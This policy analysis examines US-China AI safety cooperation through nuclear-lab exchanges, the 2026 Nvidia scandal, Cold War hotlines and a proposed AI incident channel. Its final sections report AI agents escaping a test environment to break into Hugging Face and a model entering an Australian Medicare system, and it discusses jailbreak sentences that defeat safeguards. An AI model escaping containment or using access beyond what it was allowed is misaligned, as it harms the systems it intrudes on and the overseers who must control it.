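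Scientists can teach others to secure nuclear material without explaining how a warhead works. Better security in China also protected Americans, since a terrorist could use stolen Chinese uranium anywhere. But many participants knew secrets, and scientists like to talk about their work. In December 1997 Peter Lee, an American physicist who had worked at Los Alamos and Livermore, pleaded guilty to telling Chinese scientists about classified laser research. He told them during a visit to Beijing in 1985, long before the exchanges began.

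### What the Cox Committee alleged

On 6 March 1999 *The New York Times* reported that China had used secrets stolen from Los Alamos to build smaller warheads. Two days later the laboratory fired Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born American scientist whom investigators suspected. On 25 May a House committee led by Christopher Cox, a California Republican, published a declassified version of its report on how China acquired American technology. All nine members, four of them Democrats, had approved the report.

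The committee alleged that China had stolen classified information on seven American warheads, including every type then deployed on ballistic missiles. It claimed that the thefts had made China's knowledge of warhead design equal to America's, and that Chinese spying at the laboratories almost certainly continued. It also counted scientific visits and exchanges among the ways China gathered secrets. Beijing denied the thefts and pointed out that some of the warhead data was freely available on the internet.

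| Allegation or suspicion in 1999 | What officials and courts established |
|---|---|
| China obtained secret warhead information by spying | American intelligence agencies agreed in April 1999, and thought it had probably sped up China's programme |
| The thefts brought Chinese warhead design level with America's | The agencies could not separate the effect of spying from that of open publications and China's own research, and had seen no newly deployed weapon that resulted |
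| The information on the W-88, a warhead for submarine missiles, came from Los Alamos | Many other offices and contractors had held the same information, and the FBI later widened its search |
| Wen Ho Lee gave it to China | Prosecutors never charged him with passing secrets to China |

Lee had done something seriously wrong by copying nuclear weapons codes onto tapes. Investigators never found several of the tapes, which he said he had destroyed. Prosecutors charged him with 59 offences and kept him in solitary confinement for nine months. In September 2000 he pleaded guilty to one offence, unlawfully keeping national defence information, and the judge apologised for how the government had treated him. In 2006 the government and five news organisations paid more than $1.6 million to settle his lawsuit over leaks about him.

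Within months, four scholars challenged the committee's work in *The Cox Committee Report: An Assessment*, published by Stanford University in December 1999. They found factual errors and conclusions the evidence did not support. One of them, the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, argued that the committee had not shown that China could copy American warheads from what it had obtained. Nicholas Rostow of the committee's staff replied with a list of errors in the scholars' own essays. A presidential advisory panel under Warren Rudman, a former Republican senator, took a middle position. It condemned security at the laboratories as very poor but thought some people had exaggerated possible damage into probable disaster.

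The committee was one of several reasons the laboratory exchanges stopped in 1999. On 7 May NATO aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and Beijing suspended its arms control talks with Washington. That autumn Congress restricted visits to the weapons laboratories by scientists from China and other countries it considered sensitive. Chinese scientists also had little reason to visit laboratories where a Chinese name could prompt an investigation.

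No public evidence shows that secrets leaked through the exchanges. The Chinese document that raised the alarm about the W-88 was dated 1988, six years before the programme began. In the following decade, the two countries resumed work on the security of civilian nuclear material and held another demonstration near Beijing in 2005, but the weapons laboratories never restored their earlier programme.

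The exchanges ended because people distrusted the laboratories and the Chinese state, regardless of what the scientists had discussed. So although choosing harmless subjects is necessary, it may not save a programme if there is a scandal at a participating institution.

### The Nvidia scandal

On 29 October 2026 *The New York Times* reported that American intelligence officials suspected Alice Huang, formerly of Megaspeed, a cloud computing company in Singapore, of gathering information for Beijing. She had a close relationship with Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, the American company whose chips train many frontier models. Jensen Huang, who is not related to her, resigned on 12 November. American and Singaporean authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed smuggled Nvidia chips to China. The company had bought billions of dollars' worth of them, according to Khaleej Times'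 *Alleged Chinese spy sought job, contradicts CEO on key issues* (2026).

Press accounts differ on when he confirmed the relationship. The Bloomberg report in Mint says he confirmed it before he stepped down. According to *How Jensen Huang fell* (2026), he apologised on 8 November for being unfaithful to his wife but did not name anyone. *US senators grill Nvidia CEO over affair with alleged Chinese spy* (2026) says he first publicly acknowledged an affair with Alice Huang on 3 December.

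Nobody has proved the spying allegation, and China denies it. On the day of the resignation, Attorney General Todd Blanche said that the Justice Department had not determined whether she was a spy and that the FBI was investigating. Singapore's government said its inquiry concerned commercial offences, not espionage. The inquiry did not find enough evidence to link her to suspected false declarations about servers, but police concluded that she had knowingly given inaccurate information about her role at Megaspeed. Police gave her a stern warning, and Singapore barred her from returning. Megaspeed says it obeys American export controls, according to Hindustan Times' *Democrats open probe into Nvidia influence on US Megaspeed investigation*.

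Bessent said on 20 November that the matter had not come up between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, The Straits Times reported. Trump also said he had not raised it. Both presidents had good reason to avoid the subject at a summit meant to show that relations were improving.

On 22 November Trump publicly called for Huang's return, and Nvidia's directors reinstated him the next day. Trump called Huang a "National Treasure" (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*) and said the government had no evidence that he had broken the law. Nvidia said that senior officials had given the board confidence that his return posed no security risk, and that independent directors would finish investigating whether a foreign intelligence service had targeted him.

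### Has Congress linked the scandal to the AI talks?

Congress was much harder on Jensen Huang than Trump had been. Three Republican committee chairmen had asked him for a private briefing on 5 November, before he resigned, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Seek Briefing from Jensen Huang* (2026). House investigators questioned him for nearly 12 hours on 1 December. He told them that he did not believe he had given Alice Huang sensitive information or that she was a Chinese spy (The Straits Times' *US lawmakers say Nvidia’s Huang was evasive after denying sharing secrets*). The next day, Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, told them that Alice Huang had asked for a job in Nvidia's government relations team for China while Jensen Huang was in Beijing with Trump's delegation. Jensen Huang had not mentioned this request.

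Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang conceded at a public Senate hearing on 3 December that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, but he maintained that the company had followed the rules. He admitted that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, Nvidia's place in geopolitics" (KIOS, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee*, 2026). The committee authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). House Democrats are separately asking whether Nvidia influenced the Commerce Department's investigation of Megaspeed.

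No member of Congress appears to have publicly demanded an end to the AI talks because of the scandal. In their opening statements, reproduced in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Republican chairman Tim Scott and Democrat Elizabeth Warren concentrated on chips, smuggling and Nvidia's conduct. Gregory Meeks, who led the September letter asking for sustained AI talks, is also one of the lawmakers investigating Nvidia, so he could defend the talks without seeming soft on smuggling. He is in line to chair the House Foreign Affairs Committee from January.

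The hearings did give opponents material to use later. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House China committee, complained that Huang had not known that Beijing requires its citizens to help its intelligence services. That requirement would also apply to every Chinese scientist at a technical exchange. Scott described AI as a race the United States must not lose. That view makes even harmless help to the other side hard to justify.

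Commentators disagreed about the effect on the dialogue. The Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke wrote that the scandal had ended already faint hopes of cooperation. MacCarthy (2026), in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, expected it to lead to tighter chip controls but not to stop the talks. The tighter controls came three days later, and the summit went ahead. But there has been no public confirmation of the round due on 27 November, so it is too early to say who was right about the talks.

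The resemblance to 1999 is limited, because suspicion then fell on a laboratory that took part in the exchanges, while Nvidia has no known role in the AI dialogue. A suspected agent at a company or institute that helped American negotiators test models would endanger the talks much more. Bessent has also protected himself somewhat. He pointed to the Commerce Department for not putting Megaspeed on a trade blacklist, according to Mint, and he told CNBC that America's best protection against foreign AI was for its own laboratories to keep a substantial lead (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang*). He would still find it hard to defend an exchange that visibly narrowed that lead.

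### Four ways cooperation can go wrong

Negotiators therefore need some way to decide which technical subjects are safe. The most systematic attempt is by Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*. They looked for four kinds of harm:

- Joint research could make the most advanced AI more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways.
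- It could help the rival catch up with the leading country.
- It could expose secrets outside AI, such as the weak points of a power grid that researchers were trying to protect.
- It could give the rival an opportunity for sabotage, for instance by hiding a flaw in shared software.

They then applied these tests to four areas of work and judged that rivals could cooperate more easily on verification and writing common protocols than on shared infrastructure or evaluations.

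Protocols did best because they mostly put into writing what both sides already know. Delegates can agree on a common definition of an AI incident, or a common standard for protecting models from theft, without giving access to a model or revealing how a particular company protects its own. The main danger is political, since governments and companies often use international standards to favour their own products.

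Verification, in which one country checks another's claim about, for example, how much computing power it used to train a model, also passed most of the tests. It reveals less than an open-ended inspection would. The Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory, allowed only approved sensors of a fixed resolution, so everyone knew beforehand how much the pictures would show. An inspector inside a data centre might still notice how its security works, and a country that helped build a checking tool could hide a flaw in it and later use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the software and paying outsiders to look for such flaws.

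Shared infrastructure is riskier because researchers could use the same computers for safety experiments or to build more dangerous systems. Evaluations raise a subtler problem because testers must draw out a model's full ability to learn the worst it can do, and the methods for doing that can also improve the model. Researchers found, for example, that telling a language model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks, and some developers then built the instruction into their products. Someone who wants a weapon can also use a test for weapons knowledge to measure their progress.

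These are the researchers' judgements, not measurements, and they deliberately left out how much good each kind of cooperation would do, so a subject may rank as safe because nobody would learn much from discussing it. Later work suggests that verification is less ready for use than its high ranking implies. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Ben Harack, Robert Trager and colleagues concluded that governments could already check compliance with many possible AI agreements, but that checking many of the most important ones would require more research and political action. The two countries can discuss verification tools now, even though they could not yet rely on them for an ambitious agreement.

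### What a rival would gain

The categories in Bucknall and colleagues' analysis are broad, and the risk varies widely within each. Sorting examples by what a rival could gain gives a more practical list.

| What one side might share | What the other could gain from it | A reasonable limit |
|---|---|---|
| A definition of an AI incident and a scale of seriousness | Almost nothing beyond a hint of what the first side worries about | Agree on it and publish it |
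| General methods for sound evaluations, such as checking that a model did not see the test questions in training | Slightly better measurements of its own models | Share, using harmless examples |
| Methods that draw out a model's full ability, or test questions about weapons | A more capable model, or a way to measure progress towards a weapon | Keep back |
| Verification tools | Knowledge of chips and data centres, and a chance to plant a flaw | Develop in the open, away from sensitive sites |
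| Details of a weakness in a particular model | A way past the model's safeguards | Share only after a repair, and only if the other side has the same problem |

The last row needs the most care. Suppose American testers find a sentence that makes a model ignore its safeguards and help with cyberattacks. If it works only on an American model, telling China would not make any Chinese system safer, and Chinese hackers could exploit it until the developer fixed the problem. If it also works on Chinese models, both countries have a reason to want the flaw fixed, and American officials could share the sentence once American developers had fixed their own models. Even then, sharing it is unsafe if it works on open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, because a developer cannot fix the copies other people already have.

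Information that adds nothing to a rival's abilities usually adds nothing to its safety either, so it is less reassuring than it seems when supporters of exchange argue, as they often do, that China already knows most of what it would learn. Shared definitions are an exception, because both sides benefit from using the same words for the same event even if neither learns anything new.

### The case for sharing less

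Safety and capability are hard to separate. One of the main methods for making a chatbot refuse dangerous requests is to train it on people's ratings of its answers, and the same training makes it more useful to customers. A country that is ahead has more to lose from such overlaps than the country behind it. Delegates can also give information away through their questions. If American delegates keep returning to one kind of failure, their Chinese counterparts can guess that American developers have not solved it.

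A leak could also do damage beyond the information lost, because Congress might respond to the scandal by stopping all contact, including exchanges that had never caused any harm. It nearly did this with visits to the weapons laboratories in 1999. A narrow programme gives critics fewer places to look for a leak. Chinese authorities have similar fears. MacCarthy reports that they don't want American chips in their AI systems because Washington could exploit the dependence, and they would presumably be just as suspicious of American testing software.

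### The case for sharing more

An unsafe Chinese model can hurt Americans, so the United States benefits when Chinese developers make fewer mistakes. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of permissive action links, which stop anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authority. Washington shared the devices' basic design with Moscow in the early 1960s. The early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing anything important about the weapons. The United States might similarly benefit from sharing a reliable way to stop an AI system from copying itself without human approval.

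Much contact would also continue if the governments stopped talking. American AI safety researchers have collaborated more with researchers in China than with those in any other foreign country since 2017, although most American papers on the subject have no foreign co-author. Official exchanges would therefore add less risk than critics suggest, and governments could at least choose the subjects. The United States would learn from them too. When the laboratory exchanges ended, American scientists could no longer see how China protected its nuclear material.

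Chinese specialists may now be more prepared for such a conversation. According to MacCarthy, an expert committee affiliated with China's internet regulator recently published a report on frontier AI safety that assesses threats in much the same terms as Western researchers do. Similar vocabulary makes the first row of the table easier to negotiate, but Washington cannot infer from it what Chinese laboratories do in practice.

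The case for sharing is strongest for incident definitions and general evaluation methods, because they give the rival little and an incident channel needs at least the definitions to work. It is weakest for weapons tests and unrepaired weaknesses. Bessent hopes to exchange the best methods for testing models before release, which could belong to either group. A method for checking that a test is fair would be easy to defend in Congress, but a method for measuring a model's knowledge of pathogens would not.

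He could reduce the political risk by giving delegates a written list of permitted subjects and showing it to Meeks and Moolenaar before the meeting. If another spying story broke, both men would already know what the Americans had agreed to discuss and could say so. The list would not stop a careless scientist from saying more than it allowed.

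## Channels that kept working through crises

Russia kept warning the United States before testing missiles in 2026, even though the last treaty limiting their nuclear weapons had expired that February and the two countries supported opposite sides in Ukraine. Other channels between rivals have failed when one side needed them. After a midair collision in 2001, American officials phoned Beijing for hours and could not get anyone to talk.

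### The Moscow-Washington hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, letters between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive. Khrushchev announced over Radio Moscow that he would withdraw the missiles. In June 1963, the two governments signed a memorandum on a direct link, which opened on 30 August, according to DW's *Ukraine war*.

The hotline has always carried text, not voice calls. Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)* says the original system had a teletype terminal at each end to print messages, a telegraph cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, and a radio circuit. Each government had to keep its own end working and deliver messages promptly to its leader. Smithsonian Magazine's *There Never Was Such a Thing as a Red Phone* (2013) reports that the Americans flew four of their teletype machines to Moscow and the Soviets sent machines in return. Each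 side writes in its own language and the other translates, which avoids the mistakes of a hurried interpreter and gives the reader time to think. Each government made the encryption keys for its own messages, so neither had to show the other its secret codes.

Operators test the Washington–Moscow hotline every hour, with the Americans sending on even hours and the Russians on odd ones. Americans have sent passages from Shakespeare and Mark Twain, and Russians have sent Chekhov. If the cable is cut, as it was when a farmer in Finland ploughed through it, the operators find out within an hour or so. The tests also keep trained people on duty at all times and make messages routine, so the arrival of a new one isn't alarming in itself.

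American and Soviet leaders first used the hotline in a crisis on 5 June 1967, when Israel and its Arab neighbours went to war, and they exchanged about 20 messages in six days. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the Liberty, in what Israel called a mistake. President Lyndon Johnson told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, over the hotline that American aircraft were flying to the ship, so that Soviet commanders would not think the United States was joining the war. Nixon and Brezhnev used the hotline during the 1971 war in South Asia and the 1973 war in the Middle East. In December 1979 Carter used it to protest against the invasion of Afghanistan. Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for Soviet troops, but Carter did not believe him, and the exchange did not settle the dispute.

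In July 1984, at a low point in their relations, the two governments agreed to add fax machines to the hotline. Flight 007 had been destroyed ten months earlier, and Soviet negotiators were still boycotting the missile talks. The machines would let the governments send maps, charts and drawings, according to the Aerospace Corporation's copy of the agreement. Hotline messages now travel as email.

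In June 2026 Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, said that the hotlines between Russia and the United States still worked but that the two countries had no structured dialogue on strategic stability (TASS, *Russia says no intention to dismantle elements of strategic stability with US*). So an emergency line can keep working without such a dialogue, at least once both sides have agreed on how to use it.

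### The Incidents at Sea agreement

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships and aircraft followed one another so closely that some collided. A review of a history by David Winkler, the Naval Historical Foundation's *Incidents at Sea*, says he lists some 250 hostile encounters. Both governments feared that one of them could start a war, so in May 1972 they agreed on rules:

- Ships watching the other fleet stay far enough away to avoid a collision.
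- Crews do not practise attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships.
- Captains use agreed signals to announce what they are about to do.
- Each side normally gives three to five days' notice of actions that could endanger ships or aircraft.

The agreement sets no minimum distance, so captains and pilots must rely largely on their own judgement. If one navy thinks the other has broken a rule, it complains through a naval attaché, an officer serving at an embassy, and the two navies review the year's incidents at an annual meeting. After the first meeting, they added a protocol in 1973 that banned mock attacks on non-military ships, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

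In 1980 the Americans went to Moscow for the annual review despite a dispute over incidents at sea. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes how the US Navy sent a landing ship, the Harlan County, to watch Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea that April. Washington accused Soviet ships and aircraft of six violations in eight days, then reported two more incidents. Admiral Thomas Hayward, the head of the US Navy, considered postponing the review, due on 12 May, and Pentagon officials had already thought of moving it to a neutral city because of Afghanistan. A legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, argued that the Soviets could treat a postponement as a breach and demand a new negotiation, and that the review was the proper place to complain about the Harlan County incidents.

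The Americans showed their displeasure by refusing lavish social events outside the capital. The Soviet officers were offended and kept pointing out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan. Soviet visitors had toured New York and Newport in 1979, but the 1981 delegation saw the Smithsonian museums and a home and garden store in Virginia. The working sessions stayed cordial. In 1983 the navy secretary, John Lehman, said that Soviet harassment had stopped after the Americans raised it, and that American pilots had changed how they approached Soviet bombers after the Soviets complained.

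A US plan to cut the social programme of the annual naval review with the Soviets backfired in 1985. In March a Soviet sentry in East Germany killed Major Arthur Nicholson, an American officer on an authorised observation mission. Senior officers from the two armies met privately on 12 April, reportedly to discuss the killing, though the State Department confirmed only that they had met (Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1985)). The Pentagon then announced that it would reduce or drop the review's social events because Moscow had neither apologised nor paid compensation, and the Soviets cancelled the review. Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Skip Annual Talks With U.S. on Safety at Sea* reports that this was the first review not held on schedule, so the 1984 meeting after flight 007 had gone ahead as planned.

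The Soviets accepted plain hospitality in 1980 but not in 1985, probably because in 1985 the Pentagon had publicly tied it to an apology, so Soviet admirals who attended would have appeared to accept the rebuke. The annual reviews later resumed without an apology. Moscow's defence minister apologised only in 1988, privately during a summit, and Moscow never paid compensation (Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Apologize for Killing U.S. Officer in 1985*).

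Keeping the reviews out of the press let officers be frank. Peter Schoette, an American diplomat who attended two of them in the mid-1980s, recalled that a Soviet admiral admitted a pilot had broken the agreement and promised to punish him. The U.S. Naval Institute, which published his recollection, contrasts this with recent encounters between American and Chinese forces, which leaders may first hear about on social media. Once a government has posted a video blaming the other side, its officers can hardly admit fault.

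The reviews also survived Russia's seizure of Crimea. In April 2016 two Russian attack aircraft flew low past an American destroyer, the Donald Cook, in the Baltic. When the navies met in Naples that June, the American side said such behaviour was "just not helpful", according to Stars and Stripes (2016). The pandemic prevented a review in 2020. The most recent one on public record took place in Moscow on 25 May 2021 (U.S. Navy, *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow*, 2021). The agreement remains in force, but neither navy appears to have announced a review since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

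### Notices of missile launches

In September 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in each capital. John Warner, who had negotiated the Incidents at Sea agreement, was one of the senators who had proposed the centres. The American centre is in the State Department and the Russian one is in the defence ministry. Duty officers exchange standard messages around the clock but don't negotiate.

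A May 1988 agreement requires the United States and the Soviet Union, now Russia, to notify each other through their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers at least 24 hours before launching a long-range missile from land or a submarine. Each notice must give the planned date, the launch area and the area where the warheads will land. The Russian analyst Igor Korotchenko told TASS that such notices let early-warning crews track a launch as a test and lower the risk that they will mistake it for an attack. The notices did not lapse with New START, which Korotchenko credited for them, because the 1988 agreement requires them separately.

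A launch notice helps only if it reaches the people watching the radar. In January 1995, Norway launched a research rocket to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia weeks earlier, but the message did not reach the early-warning crews, and President Boris Yeltsin's aides activated the briefcase he would use to order a nuclear strike. He concluded within minutes that Russia was not under attack.

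The system appears to have worked through 2026. On 5 March, a month after New START expired, Ryabkov told RIA Novosti, a Russian state news agency, that the launch notice agreement was operating. On 12 May Russia tested the Sarmat, its newest heavy missile. The Kremlin confirmed that it had notified Washington, and La Nouvelle Tribune's *Missile nucléaire Sarmat* (2026) says the notice went automatically through the risk reduction centre. In August the foreign ministry said again that the two countries exchanged notices, according to the Russian state outlet RT. These are all Russian statements. American reconnaissance aircraft were also in position for a Russian submarine launch on 28 October, which fits with advance notice, but Russia had also publicly warned pilots to avoid the area.

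China has no such agreement with the United States. On 6 July 2026 it fired a strategic missile from a submarine, having told several Pacific countries only hours before. Five weeks later 41 countries, including the United States, asked nuclear-armed states to give at least 24 hours' notice of launches, including the missile's class and planned path. China's disarmament ambassador replied that other countries should not exploit Beijing's "goodwill" in announcing launches (Gokce, 2026, *41 nations urge 24-hour advance notice for ballistic missile, space launches*). A Global Times editorial, republished by People's Daily as *Whom do 41 countries think they are scaring?* (2026), accused Washington of trying to control China's nuclear forces and cited analysts who thought a longer notice period was a way to probe military secrets.

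But China has exchanged launch notices with Russia under a 2009 agreement, which the two countries extended in 2020, so its objection can't be to notices as such. Russia, too, called the 41 countries' request legally baseless, even though it sends Washington the same kind of notice. Both governments evidently find it easier to keep a mutual promise with one partner than to comply with a coalition's public demand.

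### The lists India and Pakistan exchange

In December 1988 India and Pakistan agreed not to attack each other's nuclear facilities. Every 1 January, each government gives the other a list of its reactors, enrichment plants and similar sites, with their latitude and longitude. Diplomats hand over the lists at the same time in New Delhi and Islamabad.

India and Pakistan began exchanging lists of their nuclear installations in 1992. The exchange continued after the fighting at Kargil in Kashmir in 1999 and the Mumbai attacks of 2008. In May 2025 the two countries fired missiles and sent drones at each other for four days, and on 1 January 2026 they exchanged the lists again.

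Neither government publishes its list or lets the other check it, and analysts reported that each had left an enrichment plant off its first one. The lists are therefore weak evidence of what the other side owns, but a government that bombed a listed reactor could not claim it hadn't known what the building was. Both governments hand over their lists on the same day, so neither has to explain at home why it went first.

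### Calls that nobody answered

On 1 April 2001 an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided over the South China Sea. The Chinese pilot died, and the American plane landed without permission on the Chinese island of Hainan with 24 people aboard. American diplomats and commanders called their Chinese contacts for hours without reaching anyone who would discuss the collision. China held the crew for 11 days, until the United States sent a letter saying it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for the landing.

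In 2001, Chinese officials may have stayed silent because none was allowed to speak until the leadership had decided whom to blame. If so, better equipment would not have helped. The American and Chinese presidents had already agreed in 1998 to set up a direct telephone link, and their defence ministries added another in 2008. China still refused the American defence secretary's call after the balloon shootdown of February 2023, as part of its protest. Its defence ministry later said the shootdown had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

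North Korea has used its lines to the South in the same way for decades. Red Cross officials opened the first in 1971 at the border village of Panmunjom. The North has since cut or ignored lines many times, including in 2008, 2013 and 2016. It cut them again in June 2020 because activists in the South were sending leaflets across the border. It restored them in July 2021, stopped answering two weeks later because of US-South Korean military exercises, and started answering again that October. It stopped again in April 2023.

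The lines failed even though North and South Korean officials had been calling each other twice a day, with a fixed schedule and professional staff. The daily calls may even have made cutting the lines a more effective way to apply political pressure, because South Korean journalists know by lunchtime when the North doesn't answer the 9 a.m. call.

### Which features matter?

| Channel | Fixed schedule | Professional staff | Narrow purpose | Equal duties | Low publicity | Does taking part look like a concession? |
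|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow-Washington hotline | Hourly tests | Yes | No, any grave crisis | Yes | Yes | Rarely |
| Incidents at Sea | Yearly review | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | It did in 1985 |
| Launch notices | Before each launch | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | No |
| India-Pakistan lists | Every 1 January | Yes | Yes | Yes | Contents secret, exchange public | No |
| US calls to Beijing, 2001 and 2023 | None | Senior officials and ministers | No | Few written duties | No | Yes |
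| Inter-Korean lines | Two calls a day | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Six cases are too few to prove what makes a channel last, but they can rule out some simple explanations. The inter-Korean lines had professional staff, a schedule and equal duties, so these features are not enough to keep a channel open. A narrow purpose and low publicity better distinguish the channels that lasted from those that did not, although the hotline can carry a message about anything.

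The last column separates the channels best, but it is partly circular, since the clearest sign that a government sees answering as a concession is that it refuses to answer. Still, delivering a message differs in practice from answering a call. A Russian launch notice reaches Washington even when relations are bad, and nobody has to reply. A defence minister who answers a call has to say something, and the other government may describe the conversation to the press an hour later. Written messages that need only an automatic receipt avoid that problem for both governments.

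The maritime safety meetings between the American and Chinese militaries are much like Incidents at Sea, but China cancelled them for a time after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. Unlike Incidents at Sea, the 1998 agreement behind these meetings set up consultations but no rules of conduct, and Chinese officers used the meetings to object to any American patrols near China. Soviet officers could limit their complaints to how the Americans flew, because their own navy also wanted to sail and fly close to the other side.

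### Does a crisis line encourage risk?

Besides bad atmosphere, Chinese officials have a more serious objection to crisis lines. If a telephone call can keep an accident from becoming a war, Washington may feel freer to send ships and aircraft close to China's coast, where they already go far more often than Chinese forces approach California. Chinese analysts have compared such a line to a seat belt for a speeding driver. Li Shangfu, then defence minister, said in Singapore in June 2023 that the best way to avoid accidents was for foreign warships and aircraft to stay away.

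Whether a crisis line leads the United States to fly more surveillance patrols off China's coast depends on how much Washington values them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a flight is worth 5 points to the United States and has a 1 per cent chance of causing an accident. If an accident without a crisis line would lose the United States 600 points, the expected loss is 6 points a flight, so it does not fly. A line that limits the loss to 200 points reduces the expected loss to 2, so the flights begin. But if each flight is worth 20 points, the United States flies with or without a line, and the line only makes accidents less harmful to both countries.

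The United States resumed surveillance flights near China in May 2001, about five weeks after the collision, although its calls had gone unanswered. This is consistent with the United States flying whether or not China answers. China could reply that a communication line might still lead American pilots to fly closer, which the number of flights would not show. A line with rules attached would address more of China's objection than a line alone, because rules can restrain the stronger side, as they did when American pilots changed how they approached Soviet bombers.

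### Do channels last because they matter little?

A government may keep sending lists and launch notices because stopping them would not hurt its rival enough to be a useful penalty. If that is the whole explanation, an AI channel modeled on these would last for decades but do very little.

India and Pakistan offer some support for this view. Their Indus Waters Treaty of 1960, which divides the rivers they share, survived the wars of 1965 and 1971. India suspended the treaty in April 2025, the day after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir. Pakistan's farms depend on those rivers, and India lies upstream, so the treaty gave India a way to hurt Pakistan that the lists of nuclear sites did not.

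Launch notices are harder to dismiss as trivial, however, because they help prevent one of the worst mistakes a nuclear power could make. If Americans mistook the Sarmat test for an attack, Russia's own cities would be in danger, so Russia would gain nothing by withholding the notice as a penalty. A navy that follows the rules at sea likewise protects its own sailors. The climate and drug talks that China suspended in 2022 gave it much less immediate protection.

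## How an AI incident channel would work

Russia can warn Washington about a missile test a day ahead because it chooses when to launch, but AI accidents are unplanned. A company first has to notice that something has gone wrong and tell its government, and officials then have to decide whether the event is serious enough to report abroad before anyone sends a message. The other government has to confirm receipt and act on the message, and both have to decide what to tell the public. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to open an incident channel, but neither has published rules for any of these steps.

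### The July breach with a different victim

In July 2026 OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well its AI agents could attack computer systems. An agent is an AI system that carries out long tasks by itself. OpenAI meant to keep the agents inside a closed test environment, but about 700 of them got out and broke into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models. No human had told them to. The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI did not detect it until 19 July, according to AND Magazine's *The Intruder That Answers To No One*. Hugging Face had announced a break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI found that its own agents were involved. Tsinghua CISS, a security institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has cited the case as a reason for the two governments to keep communicating.

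Suppose the agents had broken into a hospital in Chengdu instead. On 11 July doctors lose access to patient records, and the hospital turns ambulances away. Since November 2025 Chinese rules have required network operators to report serious cyber incidents within hours, so officials in Beijing would probably know that night. Their investigators trace the traffic to computers in the United States. OpenAI doesn't know about the break-in for eight days, so American officials don't either. Meanwhile, Beijing has to decide how to respond to what looks like an American attack on a hospital.

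In a November article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, quoted by The Straits Times, the researcher Christopher LaRoche argued that if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure in either country, it was unclear how one government would assure the other "a deliberate attack was not underway".

The channel should carry questions as well as warnings, because an alert from Washington would have come too late. If Beijing had asked on 12 July whether any American company was running a test that matched the traffic, US officials could have asked a handful of frontier developers, and OpenAI might have found its agents a week earlier. But Beijing would have had to admit to a rival that a hospital's defences had failed.

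### From the company to its own government

Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA in October that both governments would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. In *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, Lee and Hedlin found no US federal law or regulation that specifically requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents. Two bills on the subject, the AI Incident Reporting Act and the FRONTIER Act, have stalled in Congress. Six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September, but it sets no deadline for reports and doesn't require companies to send any to regulators.

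California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, including loss of control and the theft of model weights, the files that make up a trained model. New York's RAISE Act gives developers about 72 hours to report, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*. But the reports go to state offices, which have no part in relations with China, and developers can only report what they have noticed. If a 72-hour deadline had run from 19 July, when OpenAI detected its agents, the report would have been due on 22 July, 11 days after the break-in started.

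Developers have often been slower than that. IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'* reports that OpenAI and other companies took weeks or months to disclose later breakouts, and sometimes did so only after independent researchers had found them. In November a task force set up by Trump discussed national standards for developers to report safety incidents. It also looked for ways to encourage banks, energy firms and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks. The administration has announced no mandatory rules. The federal law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats was due to lapse in early December, which gave company lawyers another reason to advise against disclosure.

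In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which belongs to Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI said this happened during an internal training and evaluation exercise, and that it had no evidence the model had reached individual patients' records. The EconoTimes account doesn't give the date when the company told the Australian government, so the length of the delay is unclear. Any delay does harm, because until officials hear about such a breach they can't close the gap, save the records that show what the intruder did, or rule out a foreign spy. Australia is an American ally and may accept that the breach was an accident, but Chinese officials who learned of a similar one months later would be more likely to suspect a cover-up.

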